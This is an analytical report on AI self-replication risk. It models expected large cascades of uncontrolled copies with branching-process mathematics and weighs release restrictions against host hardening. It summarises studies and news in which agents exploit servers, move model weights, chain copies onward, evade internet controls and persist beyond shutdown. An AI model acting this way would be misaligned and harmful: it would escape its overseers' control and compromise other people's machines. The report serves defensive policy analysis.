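# Reducing introductions versus reducing reproduction per copy in AI release policy

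## Introductions, copies and large cascades

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help. An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called its weights, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Ordinarily, a model runs in the data centre of the company that trained it or on a machine whose owner installed it, and somebody can switch it off. Safety policymakers worry that autonomous replication could produce copies that nobody responsible can switch off, and that those copies could produce more.

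A policy against large cascades can reduce how often a first uncontrolled copy appears, mostly through decisions about who may use a model and on what terms. It can also make it harder for an existing copy to produce others, mostly by protecting and monitoring the computers it would need. Epidemiologists face much the same choice when they weigh border checks on travellers against measures that slow a disease at home, and much of the vocabulary below comes from epidemiology. Little published work directly compares the two approaches for AI.

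### What copying takes

Here, a copy is an instance of an AI model running outside its owner's or developer's control, with the software it needs to act. A stolen file of weights on a disk is not yet a copy, because nothing is running. A language model only turns text into more text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to give it a goal, pass its commands to the machine and feed back the results.

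*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the ability to replicate into four parts. The system must obtain its weights, which at a careful developer means getting a very large file past security. It must get itself running on another computer. It must obtain the money or computing power that new copies need. Finally, it must persist, keeping its access to the computer and evading human control. For a chain of copies to continue, each new copy must do the same. AISI infers that a model that fails some of the parts probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes each part separately may still fail to combine them.

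*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which models attempted every step of copying themselves to another machine. The agent looked for a flaw in a web application on the target machine, used it to extract login details, gained administrator rights, transferred the weights and harness, started the model and checked that it answered. In the chained version, it also gave the new instance its original instructions and set it to attack the next machine. Obtaining the weights is easy when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run them. In some runs the agent fetched the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, although its instructions had not suggested this.

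Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by patching the flaws it exploits. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an experimental worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out an attack for each machine it targets. By reading published advisories, the worm exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Patching a flaw closes only one of the paths open to such a worm.

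The Mirai botnet of 2016, a network of hijacked devices, already ran on many kinds of hardware, but people had to adapt it to each one. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who studied Mirai, makes this point in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). He expects AI to take over that work, which would change the economics of attacks more than their nature.

Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI copy is also hampered by its size. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, stresses that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every hop would make a lot of noise. Another expert, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, points to the resources a large model needs once it arrives. So an AI worm can attack a wider range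 of machines than a conventional worm, but far fewer of those machines can run a full copy.

Researchers have found ways around the handicap, which complicates counting copies. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that a team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran one fairly large model slowly across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. In Guan and colleagues' worm, hijacked computers with a graphics processor run the model, and weaker devices send them queries. Bailey objects that splitting up a model like this is not worm-like self-replication, since the devices don't each receive a complete copy. The definition above resolves most of this. Fifteen boxes that together run one model hold one copy, and a hijacked camera that only forwards queries holds none. The number of infected machines can therefore be much higher than the number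 of copies.

### A family tree of copies

Suppose one uncontrolled copy starts up on a neglected server and makes three more copies before the server's owner notices and deletes it. One of those three makes two copies, another makes one, and the last makes none. Of the three copies in the third generation, two make none and one makes a single copy, which stops before it can make any. The four generations contain one, three, three and one copies, for a total of eight.

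The tree above began with an introduction, also called a seeding, which is an event that puts a first uncontrolled copy into the world independently of earlier copies. The introduction rate, λ, is the expected number of introductions per year. The eight copies in the tree together form a cascade. A cascade is large if it reaches at least a stated size n. From here on, the running example uses n = 1,000 copies.

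The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further copies that one copy makes before it stops or somebody removes it. It is an expectation over many copies in similar circumstances, including those in trees that are still growing. The average from a single finished tree is not R, because every copy except the first came from another copy. The number of copies made is therefore always one less than the total number of copies, and the average is below one whatever the underlying conditions were. The eight copies in the tree, for example, made seven further copies, or 0.875 each.

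R = 1 is the critical point. If R is 0.8, 1,000 copies lead on average to 800 in the next generation, then 640, then 512, and every such cascade eventually ends without intervention. If R is 1.2, the same 1,000 copies lead on average to 1,200, then 1,440, and growth continues until the available machines run out or something else stops it. Even above the critical point, a cascade can end by chance, for example if the first copy makes no others. At R = 1.2, if the number of new copies each copy makes is independent and follows a Poisson distribution, about two in three introductions die out.

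Below the critical point, every cascade eventually ends, but it can grow large first. In an invented example, each copy has a 9 per cent chance of finding a badly guarded cluster of machines, where it makes ten further copies, and otherwise it makes none. R, the average number of further copies each copy makes, is therefore 0.9. In this example, 91 per cent of introductions stop at a single copy. In the other 9 per cent, the first copy makes ten more, each of which starts a branch averaging ten copies, counting itself, so the whole cascade averages 101. About 15 introductions in 10,000 reach 1,000 copies.

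That result depends heavily on how much the number of further copies varies from one copy to the next. If R stays at 0.9 but further copies arise independently (a Poisson distribution), only about one introduction in 100,000 reaches 1,000 copies. With R at 0.99 under the same assumption, about one in 60 does. All these figures come from applying the standard theory of branching processes to assumed inputs, because nobody has measured R for AI copies at large.

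### How a first copy gets loose

The most familiar route is theft, in which an intruder or an employee takes the weights of a model that its developer keeps private and runs them somewhere the developer cannot reach. One theft can lead to many introductions because λ counts each launch, and a thief can launch the model repeatedly or give the file to others.

A model can also leave its test environment without anyone intending it. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. This was serious, but on the public account it was not an introduction in the sense used here. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates breaking in and breaking out, both of which have happened, from full escape,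 which he still classes as hypothetical. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, relaying TechCrunch, notes that engineers have so far contained such incidents by turning the models off, which would not be enough if copies were running on other people's equipment. In the same article, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that unauthorised copying may be most likely inside an environment already built to run powerful models, where the servers and software are in place.

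Introductions can also be deliberate, since a user with ordinary access to a developer's service could instruct an agent to spread. The user of a private model never holds its weights, so the agent would have to copy some other model. Air and colleagues tested this arrangement by having Anthropic's and OpenAI's models install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The developer could cut off the agent that launched the Qwen copy, but not the copy itself. Criminals already run attack software with little supervision. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* describes a system on an exposed server that wrote and launched exploits by itself, using both cloud-based and locally run models, though the account mentions no self-copying.

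Someone with downloaded open weights can launch a worm without a theft, a breakout or an account with a developer. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran entirely on an open-weight model, so no company could have refused it service or slowed it down. Safeguards inside the model offer little help. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that there is not yet a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

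### Two strategies and the quantities they change

Introduction limits are measures that lower λ. They include release restrictions, controls on who may use a model, and launch caps, which limit how many instances of a model may run, or may run with tools or internet access. A launch cap works because fewer running instances have fewer chances to escape.

Reproduction limits lower R. They include host hardening (making computers harder to break into), detection and removal of copies, and controls on the computing power that copies would need. A copy makes fewer successors if the machines it encounters are better defended, or if somebody finds and removes it on its second day instead of its thirtieth.

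Both strategies aim to reduce N, the expected count of large cascades per year. N equals λ, the number of introductions per year, multiplied by the chance that one introduction becomes a large cascade. With 20 introductions a year and the chance of 15 in 10,000 from the invented case above, N is 0.03, or one large cascade in about 33 years. Introduction limits reduce the 20, and reproduction limits reduce the 15 in 10,000. A strategy's leverage is the percentage by which N falls when the quantity it targets, λ or R, falls by one per cent.

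The two categories overlap a little in practice. Publishing a model's weights plainly raises λ, since more people can launch it. It may also raise R, because a copy that can download its weights from a public repository doesn't have to transfer them itself. Release restrictions count as introduction limits because they mainly affect λ.

### Where the worry came from, and whether it has happened

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at the evaluation group now called METR began systematic tests of what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. The agents they built from the language models of the day completed only the easiest tasks. In 2024 METR set out its rogue replication threat model, which, as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class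 of threat.

Developers then gave autonomous replication less weight in their own rules, even as the capability grew. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stronger safeguards but had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. Anthropic raised the subject again in October 2026, when it projected that models small enough to run on cheap household devices could become capable of autonomous replication by the end of the year. The evidence came from a simplified test network with some security measures removed, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, as Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI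 could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports.

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of AI copies, one that persists without new introductions, outside a laboratory. O'Reilly knew of no case in the wild when he commented on the work Air and colleagues published in May. TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* also describes AI worms as existing in experiments, not in the field. According to Albeu, the remaining obstacles are lasting access to servers and the money to pay for them.

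Some reports of rogue AI have been false alarms. In November, a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug caused outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, according to IBTimes UK, but the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was involved. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searches for exposed language models and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Hijacking a model that somebody else already runs differs from setting up a new copy, though a program that can hijack models has some of the skills needed to set up copies.

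The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against large cascades than against small ones. Many owners and security firms would have a chance to notice a thousand copies breaking into new machines, but a handful that ran for a week on a neglected server and then stopped could easily have left no public trace.

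## Calculating the expected number of large cascades

The calculation starts with a choice of n. In symbols, the expected count is then

N = λ × P(T ≥ n),

where P(T ≥ n) is the chance that T, the total number of copies in one cascade, is at least n. The introduction rate λ has to come from evidence or assumption, so nearly all the mathematics goes into P(T ≥ n).

The choice of n depends on the harm somebody wants to prevent. No theory determines it, and the 1,000 in the running example is only a round number. T counts every copy that ever ran, including those since deleted. Below the critical point, a cascade that ends at around 1,000 copies typically has only a few dozen in its largest generation. Somebody worried about how many copies run at once therefore needs a larger n than somebody worried about the total number of break-ins.

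The running example also assumes 10,000 introductions a year (λ). This value is large to keep the results readable and isn't an estimate. N is proportional to λ, so with the 20 introductions a year from the earlier illustration, every count would be 500 times smaller.

### The branching model

The standard way to find P(T ≥ n) is to use a Galton-Watson branching process. Francis Galton and Henry William Watson published it in 1874 to calculate the chance that a family name dies out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé analysed the same process independently, according to *Left-continuous random walk on ℤ and the parity of its hitting times* (2024).

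In the model as applied to AI, each copy makes a random number of further copies, X, and then stops. X is independent across copies and has the same probability distribution for each, with mean R. The model doesn't specify how long a generation takes, so N counts the introductions in a year that eventually grow into large cascades, even if some take much longer than a year.

The usual choice of distribution for X is the Poisson distribution, which suits a copy that has very many opportunities to spread, each with a small and independent chance of success. For example, if a copy probes 10,000 machines and has a 9 in 100,000 chance of installing itself on each one, it makes 0.9 further copies on average, and X is very nearly Poisson. About 41 per cent of such copies make no others, 37 per cent make one, and the rest make two or more.

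With Poisson offspring, the total size of a cascade follows the Borel distribution:

P(T = k) = e^(−Rk) (Rk)^(k−1) / k!

The first two cases are easy to check by hand. A cascade stops at one copy if the first copy makes no others, which has probability e^(−R). It stops at two if the first copy makes exactly one other, with probability Re^(−R), and that one makes none, with probability e^(−R). Multiplying gives Re^(−2R), which is the formula's value for k = 2. (Textbooks often write λ for the mean number of offspring, which is R here.)

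### Where the formula comes from

In the derivation, an investigator goes through a family tree one copy at a time, keeping a list of copies still to examine. The list starts with only the original copy. At each step the investigator crosses off one copy and adds the X copies that it made, so the length of the list changes by X − 1. The cascade is over when the list is empty, and the number of steps equals the number of copies. For the eight-copy tree described earlier, the list has lengths 1, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and finally 0.

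For a cascade to total k copies, those copies must together have produced exactly k − 1 copies. The sum of k independent Poisson variables, each with mean R, is Poisson with mean Rk, so the chance that the sum equals k − 1 is e^(−Rk) (Rk)^(k−1) / (k−1)!.

This is too high, because it includes sequences in which the list would have run out early. If the first copy makes no others, the cascade ends at one copy whatever numbers come next. We can correct this by arranging the k numbers in a circle. Exactly one of the k possible starting points gives a list that lasts until step k. In the eight-copy tree the numbers are 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Starting from the 3, the list lasts all eight steps, but starting from the 2 it runs out after four. All the starting points are equally likely, so only 1/k of the probability counts, and dividing by k turns the (k−1)! in the denominator into k!.

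Roch (2023) proves the claim about starting points in *Branching processes*, using a lemma by Spitzer. Remco van der Hofstad proves the same result by induction in his textbook *Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. Both proofs use the Poisson assumption only in the last step, so the same method shows that, for any distribution of X, the chance that a cascade totals k is 1/k times the chance that k copies together make k − 1 others.

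*Random subgraphs of the 2D Hamming graph* (2008) calls this the Otter-Dwass formula, after Otter, who found it for a single ancestor, and Dwass, who extended it to several. The extension is useful for thefts because a thief may start several copies at once. Starting ten copies counts as ten introductions, and each of the ten cascades has the usual chance of becoming large, but somebody assessing the theft as a whole may care more about the combined total. At R = 0.9, the ten cascades together have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching 1,000 copies, around 25 times the chance for a single introduction.

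The formula also appears in queueing theory. In *Conditional Limit Theorems for Branching Processes*, the "offspring" of a customer are the people who arrive during that customer's service, and T is the number of customers the server handles before the first break. A server who can only just keep up will occasionally work for a very long time without a break. Similarly, when R is slightly below 1, a cascade will occasionally grow very large.

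P(T ≥ n) is one minus the sum of the formula from k = 1 to n − 1. A spreadsheet can calculate this, but the factorial of 999 is too large for it to handle directly. It can instead calculate the logarithm of each term, −Rk + (k−1) ln(Rk) − ln(k!), using the built-in log-gamma function for ln(k!), and then take the exponential. The same subtraction works when R is above 1, because the remaining probability covers all cascades that reach n, whether or not they ever end.

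### At the critical point and below it

Summing a thousand terms gives an answer but little sense of why it comes out as it does. An approximation helps. For large k, Stirling's formula replaces k! with √(2πk) (k/e)^k. At R = 1 nearly everything then cancels, leaving

P(T = k) ≈ 1 / (√(2π) k^(3/2)).

Adding this up from n onwards gives

P(T ≥ n) ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For n = 1,000, this chance is 0.0252, or about one introduction in 40. Quadrupling n only halves the chance. Every cascade at R = 1 eventually ends, but very large cascades are common enough to make the average size infinite.

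Below the critical point, the approximation for P(T = k) gains a factor of e^(−Ik)/R, where I = R − 1 − ln R. When R is close to 1, I is approximately (1−R)²/2. The extra factor makes little difference while k is well below 2/(1−R)², and cuts the probability exponentially beyond that. The cutoff is at about 200 copies for R = 0.90, 800 for R = 0.95 and 20,000 for R = 0.99. (Readers who check the corresponding formula in the online notes for *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* will find √k where k^(3/2) belongs. The notes' next formula, for R = 1, has the right power.)

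The investigator's list shows why the cutoff depends on the square of the distance between R and 1. The list shrinks by 1 − R per step on average, so after k steps this drift has removed about k(1−R) copies. Over the same k steps, chance moves the length up or down by roughly √k. While k is small, the effect of chance can easily be larger than the drift. The two are equal when k is 1/(1−R)², and in much longer cascades the drift is almost always larger. Halving the gap between R and 1 therefore makes the cutoff four times larger.

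The threshold of 1,000 copies is far above the cutoff for R = 0.90, slightly above it for R = 0.95 and well below it for R = 0.99. At R = 0.99, an introduction is about two-thirds as likely to produce a large cascade as it is at the critical point.

The average size of a cascade is much easier to calculate. Successive generations contain an average of 1, R, R², ... copies, which add up to 1/(1−R) when R is below 1. The average cascade is therefore 10 copies at R = 0.90 and 100 at R = 0.99. But the average is a poor guide to how often large cascades occur. At R = 0.90, the 10,000 introductions in the running example would produce about 100,000 copies a year, yet a cascade of at least 1,000 copies would occur only about once a decade.

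### Above the critical point

Once R exceeds 1, some cascades in the model never end. The chance of this, the survival probability s, comes from thinking about the first copy's successors. Let q be the chance that a cascade dies out. If the first copy makes i others, the cascade dies out only if all i of their branches do, which has probability q^i. Averaging over the Poisson distribution of i gives q = e^(−R(1−q)). Since s = 1 − q,

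1 − s = e^(−Rs).

Zero always solves this equation, and up to R = 1 it is the only solution that is a valid probability. Above R = 1 there is also a positive solution, which is the survival probability. Starting with s = 1 and repeatedly replacing s with 1 − e^(−Rs) converges to it. At R = 1.1 the survival probability is 0.176, so about 82 per cent of introductions die out even though each copy produces more than one new copy on average. *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* gives the approximation s ≈ 2(R − 1) just above the critical point. This gives 0.02 at R = 1.01, which is very close to the true value of 0.0197, and 0.2 at R = 1.1, which is a little high.

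By the duality principle, cascades above the critical point that die out have the same distribution as cascades below it. For Poisson offspring, a cascade with reproduction number R that dies out has the same distribution as one with reproduction number Rq, where q is the probability of dying out. For R = 1.1, Rq is 0.906. Suppose investigators have found several small groups of AI copies, all of which have since stopped. They can't tell from the groups' sizes whether R was 0.906, in which case every future cascade will end too, or 1.1, in which case about one in six won't. To tell, they would also need to know how many introductions had not ended. Harris (1948), in *Branching Processes*, derived maximum-likelihood estimates of R and of the probability of each number of offspring, but nobody has suitable records for AI copies.

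### The running example

The counts below are for 10,000 introductions a year and n = 1,000. They were calculated for this report from the Borel formula, using assumed values of both λ and R.

| R | Average cascade size | Chance that an introduction reaches 1,000 copies | N, large cascades per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.0015 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0166 | 166 |
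| 1.00 | infinite | 0.0252 | 252 |
| 1.01 | infinite | 0.0361 | 361 |
| 1.10 | infinite | 0.176 | 1,761 |

N rises about 150-fold as R goes from 0.90 to 0.95, but by only about 50% as R goes from 0.99 to 1.00. The effect of lowering R therefore depends heavily on where R starts.

N changes smoothly as R passes 1. That point is a sharp threshold for cascades that never end, but cascades can reach 1,000 copies on either side of it. At R = 1.01, about 164 of the 361 large cascades eventually die out. Lowering R from 1.01 to 0.99 would be worthwhile for a policymaker who wants to avoid cascades of 1,000 copies, since it would cut N by more than half, but it would still leave 166 a year.

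The choice of n also matters much more in some rows than in others. If "large" meant 100 copies instead of 1,000, the count would rise from 252 to about 800 at R = 1, and from 0.1 to about 174 at R = 0.90. Two analysts who agreed that R was 0.90 could therefore disagree about whether large cascades were routine or rare only because they chose different values of n, so anyone quoting N should also state n.

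### The chance of at least one

N is an average, and somebody deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a large cascade happens at all. If introductions occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of large cascades in a year has a Poisson distribution with mean N. The chance of none is e^(−N), so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−N).

When N is small, the chance of at least one large cascade in a year is almost the same as N. At R = 0.90 in the running example, N is 0.1 and the chance is about 9 per cent in a given year, or about 63 per cent over ten years. At R = 0.95, N is 15 and a year without a large cascade would be extremely unlikely.

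With only 20 introductions a year, the annual chance of at least one large cascade is about 3 per cent at R = 0.95, 28 per cent at R = 0.99, 40 per cent at R = 1 and 97 per cent at R = 1.1. Once the expected number, N, is well above 1, this chance stops being informative. Cutting N from 1,761 to 166 prevents about 1,600 large cascades a year but leaves the chance of at least one at practically 100 per cent. The expected number is the better measure when harm adds up across cascades, and the chance of at least one is better when a single large cascade would do most of the damage.

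### What the model assumes

The formula N = λ × P(T ≥ n) holds even if introductions arrive in bunches, provided each has the same chance of becoming large, because averages add whether or not the events behind them are related. The formula 1 − e^(−N) assumes that introductions are independent, which could be false if a single leaked file leads to hundreds of launches.

The assumption that R is the same for every copy is harder to defend. A copy on a well-connected server with several graphics processors will probably spread more easily than one running slowly on cheap hardware. Roch describes a multitype branching process, in which each type of copy has its own distribution of offspring. Suppose a copy on a good server makes on average 0.5 copies on other good servers and 2 on poor machines, while a copy on a poor machine makes 0.1 on good servers and 0.4 on other poor machines. The first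 type makes 2.5 copies on average and the second makes 0.5. Whether the cascade can continue indefinitely depends on the largest eigenvalue of the table of averages, which here is 0.9. Because this is below 1, every cascade eventually ends, but an analyst who had observed only copies on good servers would have concluded that the population was growing rapidly.

R could also change as a cascade grows. Defenders might notice the first few hundred copies and start removing later ones faster, which would make large cascades rarer than the formula predicts. If R is the same for every copy but unknown, using a single best guess for it can give a badly wrong N, because the counts in the table rise unevenly.

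The earlier formula assumes Poisson offspring. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) states a theorem of Otter's that covers a wide class of offspring distributions. The chance of a total of exactly k is again proportional to k^(−3/2) times an exponential cutoff, but the position of the cutoff depends on the distribution. Near the critical point, the cutoff is at about 2σ²/(1−R)², where σ² is the variance of X. For Poisson offspring, σ² equals R, which gives roughly the earlier formula.

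This explains why large cascades were much more common in the invented case of the badly guarded clusters than with Poisson offspring at the same R of 0.9. The variance with the clusters is 8.2, which raises the cutoff from about 200 copies to about 1,700. More variable spreading can also make large cascades less likely. If 10 per cent of copies made ten others each and the rest made none, R would be exactly 1 and the running example would produce about 84 large cascades a year instead of 252, because nine in ten introductions would stop at the first copy.

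Finally, the model has an unlimited supply of hosts, whereas a real copy may try to use a machine that another copy already occupies. *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* analyzes this effect in a network where every pair of machines has the same small chance of being connected. Each newly explored machine leaves fewer unexplored ones, so the average number of successors gradually falls. The book proves that a cluster in this network is no more likely to reach a given size than a branching process with the same chances and an unlimited supply of machines. Above the critical point, the largest cluster covers a fixed share of the network instead of growing forever.

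The effect of using up hosts depends on how many machines can run a full copy. If there are a million suitable hosts, a cascade that has used up 1,000 of them has lowered R by only about 0.1 per cent. If there are 5,000, it has lowered R by at least a fifth, which would take a cascade that started at R = 1.2 below the critical point before it became large. A capable model needs far more memory and computing power than a conventional worm, so the number of suitable hosts for AI copies could be as low as 5,000, in which case the counts in the table are too high.

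## Which strategy lowers the count more

N is proportional to λ, so a 1 per cent cut in λ always lowers N by 1 per cent, which gives λ a leverage of 1 whatever R is and whatever size counts as large. The leverage of R depends on R itself and on that size. In the running example, with Poisson offspring and n = 1,000, it is about 114 at R = 0.90 and 39 at R = 1, so cutting R lowers N much more than cutting λ by the same percentage. Introduction limits do better if R is well above 1, or if the harm depends on the total number of copies and R is below a half. The advantage of reproduction limits is much smaller if a few copies do most of the copying.

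### Below the critical point

The leverage of R follows from the Borel formula. The chance that a cascade totals exactly j copies depends on R only through the factor e^(−Rj) R^(j−1), whose logarithm is −Rj + (j−1) ln R. (The letter j replaces the earlier k, because k has another meaning below.) Differentiating with respect to R and multiplying by R gives the percentage change in that chance for a 1 per cent rise in R:

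(j − 1) − Rj = (1 − R)j − 1

A cascade of j copies needs j − 1 acts of copying, and a 1 per cent rise in R makes each of them 1 per cent more likely. The same rise makes it less likely that the j copies make no others, which lowers the cascade's probability by R per cent for each copy. Overall, the rise makes a cascade less likely when j is below 1/(1−R). At R = 0.90, a cut in R therefore makes cascades of fewer than ten copies slightly more common and those of more than ten rarer.

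P(T ≥ n) adds up the chances of all sizes from n upwards. Its percentage change is the average of theirs, weighted by how common each size is, so

leverage of R = (1 − R) · E[T | T ≥ n] − 1,

where E[T | T ≥ n] is the average size of the cascades that reach n. At R = 0.90, cascades that reach 1,000 copies average about 1,153, and 0.1 × 1,153 − 1 is about 114.

At R = 1 that average is infinite and the formula gives no answer, but the leverage can be calculated from the percentage change above, which is −1 for every size. A 1 per cent cut in R therefore makes each size below 1,000 about 1 per cent more common. Cascades below 1,000 copies account for 97.48 per cent of introductions, so their share rises by about 0.97 percentage points, and the 2.52 per cent share that reaches 1,000 falls by the same amount. The leverage is 97.48/2.52, or about 39.

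The table applies these formulas to the running example of 10,000 introductions a year. When R is above 1, the leverage comes from the same derivative, summed over the cascades that stay below 1,000 copies. As before, the inputs are assumptions.

| R | N, large cascades per year | Leverage of R | Fall in N from a 1 per cent cut in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 114 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 72 | 53% |
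| 0.99 | 166 | 44 | 38% |
| 1.00 | 252 | 39 | 34% |
| 1.01 | 361 | 33 | 30% |
| 1.10 | 1,761 | 10 | 10% |

N can't fall by 114 per cent. Leverage is a rate that applies to very small changes, and a 1 per cent cut is already large enough for the two columns to differ. The last column is more practical. At R = 0.95, lowering R by 1 per cent prevents as many large cascades as lowering λ by 53 per cent.

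The proportional advantage of cutting R shrinks as R approaches 1, but a given cut prevents more large cascades. Lowering R from 0.90 to 0.89 prevents about 0.07 large cascades a year, because only one a decade occurs at R = 0.90. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.94 prevents about 8 a year, and from 1.00 to 0.99 about 86. A policymaker who looked only at the proportional advantage would wrongly conclude that reproduction limits matter most at R = 0.90, where the problem is already small.

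### Offsetting a rise in introductions

People making release decisions often have to weigh a large change in λ against a small change in R. Publishing a model that can copy itself, like those Air and colleagues tested, could multiply the number of introductions.

If λ rises tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 a year, while R stays at 0.95, N rises from 15 to 152. Lowering R from 0.95 to about 0.924, a cut of less than 3 per cent, brings N back to 15. Lowering R to about 0.903 would offset even a hundredfold rise in λ. If R starts at 1.00, where N is less sensitive to R, it has to fall to about 0.957 to offset a tenfold rise.

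Small increases in R raise the count as sharply as small cuts lower it, so this doesn't by itself justify releasing models freely and hardening hosts. If λ falls tenfold and R rises from 0.95 to 0.988, N ends up where it started. Anyone who accepts ten times as many introductions in exchange for a planned 3 per cent cut in R would need to be sure of achieving the cut and show that the release itself doesn't raise R.

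### Counting copies instead of cascades

Large cascades are the right thing to count if the main danger is a population of copies too big to clean up. If each copy does roughly the same damage, say by breaking into one more company, then the total number of copies matters more. Below the critical point the average cascade has 1/(1−R) copies, so the expected total per year is

λ / (1 − R).

λ again has a leverage of 1. The logarithm of 1/(1−R) is −ln(1−R), whose derivative is 1/(1−R), so the leverage of R on total copies is R/(1−R). This equals 1 at R = 0.5. Below that, cutting introductions by a small percentage prevents more copies than cutting R by the same percentage. Above it, R has the advantage, with a leverage of 9 at R = 0.90 and 99 at R = 0.99, and no upper limit as R approaches 1.

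*Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020) is the closest published comparison of the two strategies, and it uses this measure for diseases that people catch from animals. Mummah and colleagues point out that when R is below 1, a share R of all cases come from other people and the remaining 1 − R come from animals. In AI terms, at R = 0.5 half of all copies are introductions and half are copies of copies, so it makes sense that the two strategies tie there. Their model supports concentrating on introductions only when R is low, though they recognise the intuition for doing so in general, since every cascade starts with an introduction. Many real diseases do have a low R. Of the self-limiting diseases for which they list an R, only Lassa fever, at 0.73, is above 0.5.

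The crossover moves up when the cuts are large. If the first strategy leaves a fraction c_z of introductions and the second leaves a fraction c_R of the reproduction number, Mummah and colleagues show that the two prevent equally many cases at

R = (1 − c_z) / (1 − c_z c_R).

Cutting introductions (λ) lowers the count more than an equal proportional cut in reproduction per copy (R) when R is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for very small cuts and 0.67 for cuts of a half. At R = 0.60, for example, an average introduction leads to 2.5 copies. Halving λ lowers this to 1.25 copies per original introduction, while halving R lowers it only to 1.43. Ending all introductions prevents every copy, but ending all reproduction still leaves the first copy of each cascade.

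These comparisons assume that the lower R applies to every copy from the start. This is reasonable for host hardening, which is in place before a copy arrives, but less so for a response that begins after someone notices a cascade. Mummah and colleagues also give formulas for controls that begin after some generations have passed. At R = 0.90, where the average introduction leads to ten copies, halving R from the start reduces the average to 1.8. If the halving begins after one generation, the average is 2.6, and after three it is 4.0. After five generations it is 5.2, slightly more than the 5 that halving λ would give. Delay matters less for large cascades, since one that reaches 1,000 copies near the critical point typically runs for several dozen generations.

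At R = 0.90, a policy could eliminate cascades of at least 1,000 copies and leave the total number of copies almost unchanged, because only about one copy in 900 belongs to a cascade that large. The rest are in the many smaller cascades. At R = 0.99, about three-quarters of copies are in the large cascades. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) suggests the same weighting for diseases, judging the overall burden by the size of the chain a randomly chosen case belongs to rather than the size of a randomly chosen chain.

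Weighting by copies also explains why the two leverage formulas look so different even though they are closely related. A randomly chosen copy belongs to a cascade that averages 1/(1−R)² copies. Replacing E[T | T ≥ n] with that average in the leverage formula for large cascades gives R/(1−R). In both cases, the leverage of R depends on the size of the cascades that contain the harm, so R matters little if even tiny cascades count as harmful. At R = 0.90, the leverage of R on cascades of at least two copies is only about 0.6, so limiting introductions lowers the count more. For cascades of at least three copies it is 1.1, and the two strategies are about equal. It rises to 3.3 for at least ten copies, 18 for at least a hundred and 114 for at least a thousand.

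Overlapping cascades also affect how many copies run at the same time. In *Modeling spillover dynamics* (2024), Saldaña, Stollenwerk and colleagues simulated a disease that passes from animals to people. Infections followed much the same course with a reproduction number of about 0.9 among people as they did with no human transmission and a hundred times the rate of spillover from animals. When they raised the spillover rate tenfold at 0.9, the number infected briefly grew exponentially, as in a classic epidemic. So a rising number of AI copies would not prove that R had passed 1, since frequent introductions could have the same effect. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, derives the corresponding result for AI agents, that if authorised systems produce escapes at an increasing rate, the uncontrolled population grows even though every escaped lineage is shrinking.

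### Above the critical point

When R is well above 1, nearly every cascade that reaches 1,000 copies is one that would never die out in the model. Such a cascade can be called a take-off. The expected number of take-offs per year is λs, where s is the survival probability from the equation 1 − s = e^(−Rs). Differentiating both sides of that equation and rearranging gives the leverage of R on the number of take-offs:

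R(1 − s) / (1 − R(1 − s))

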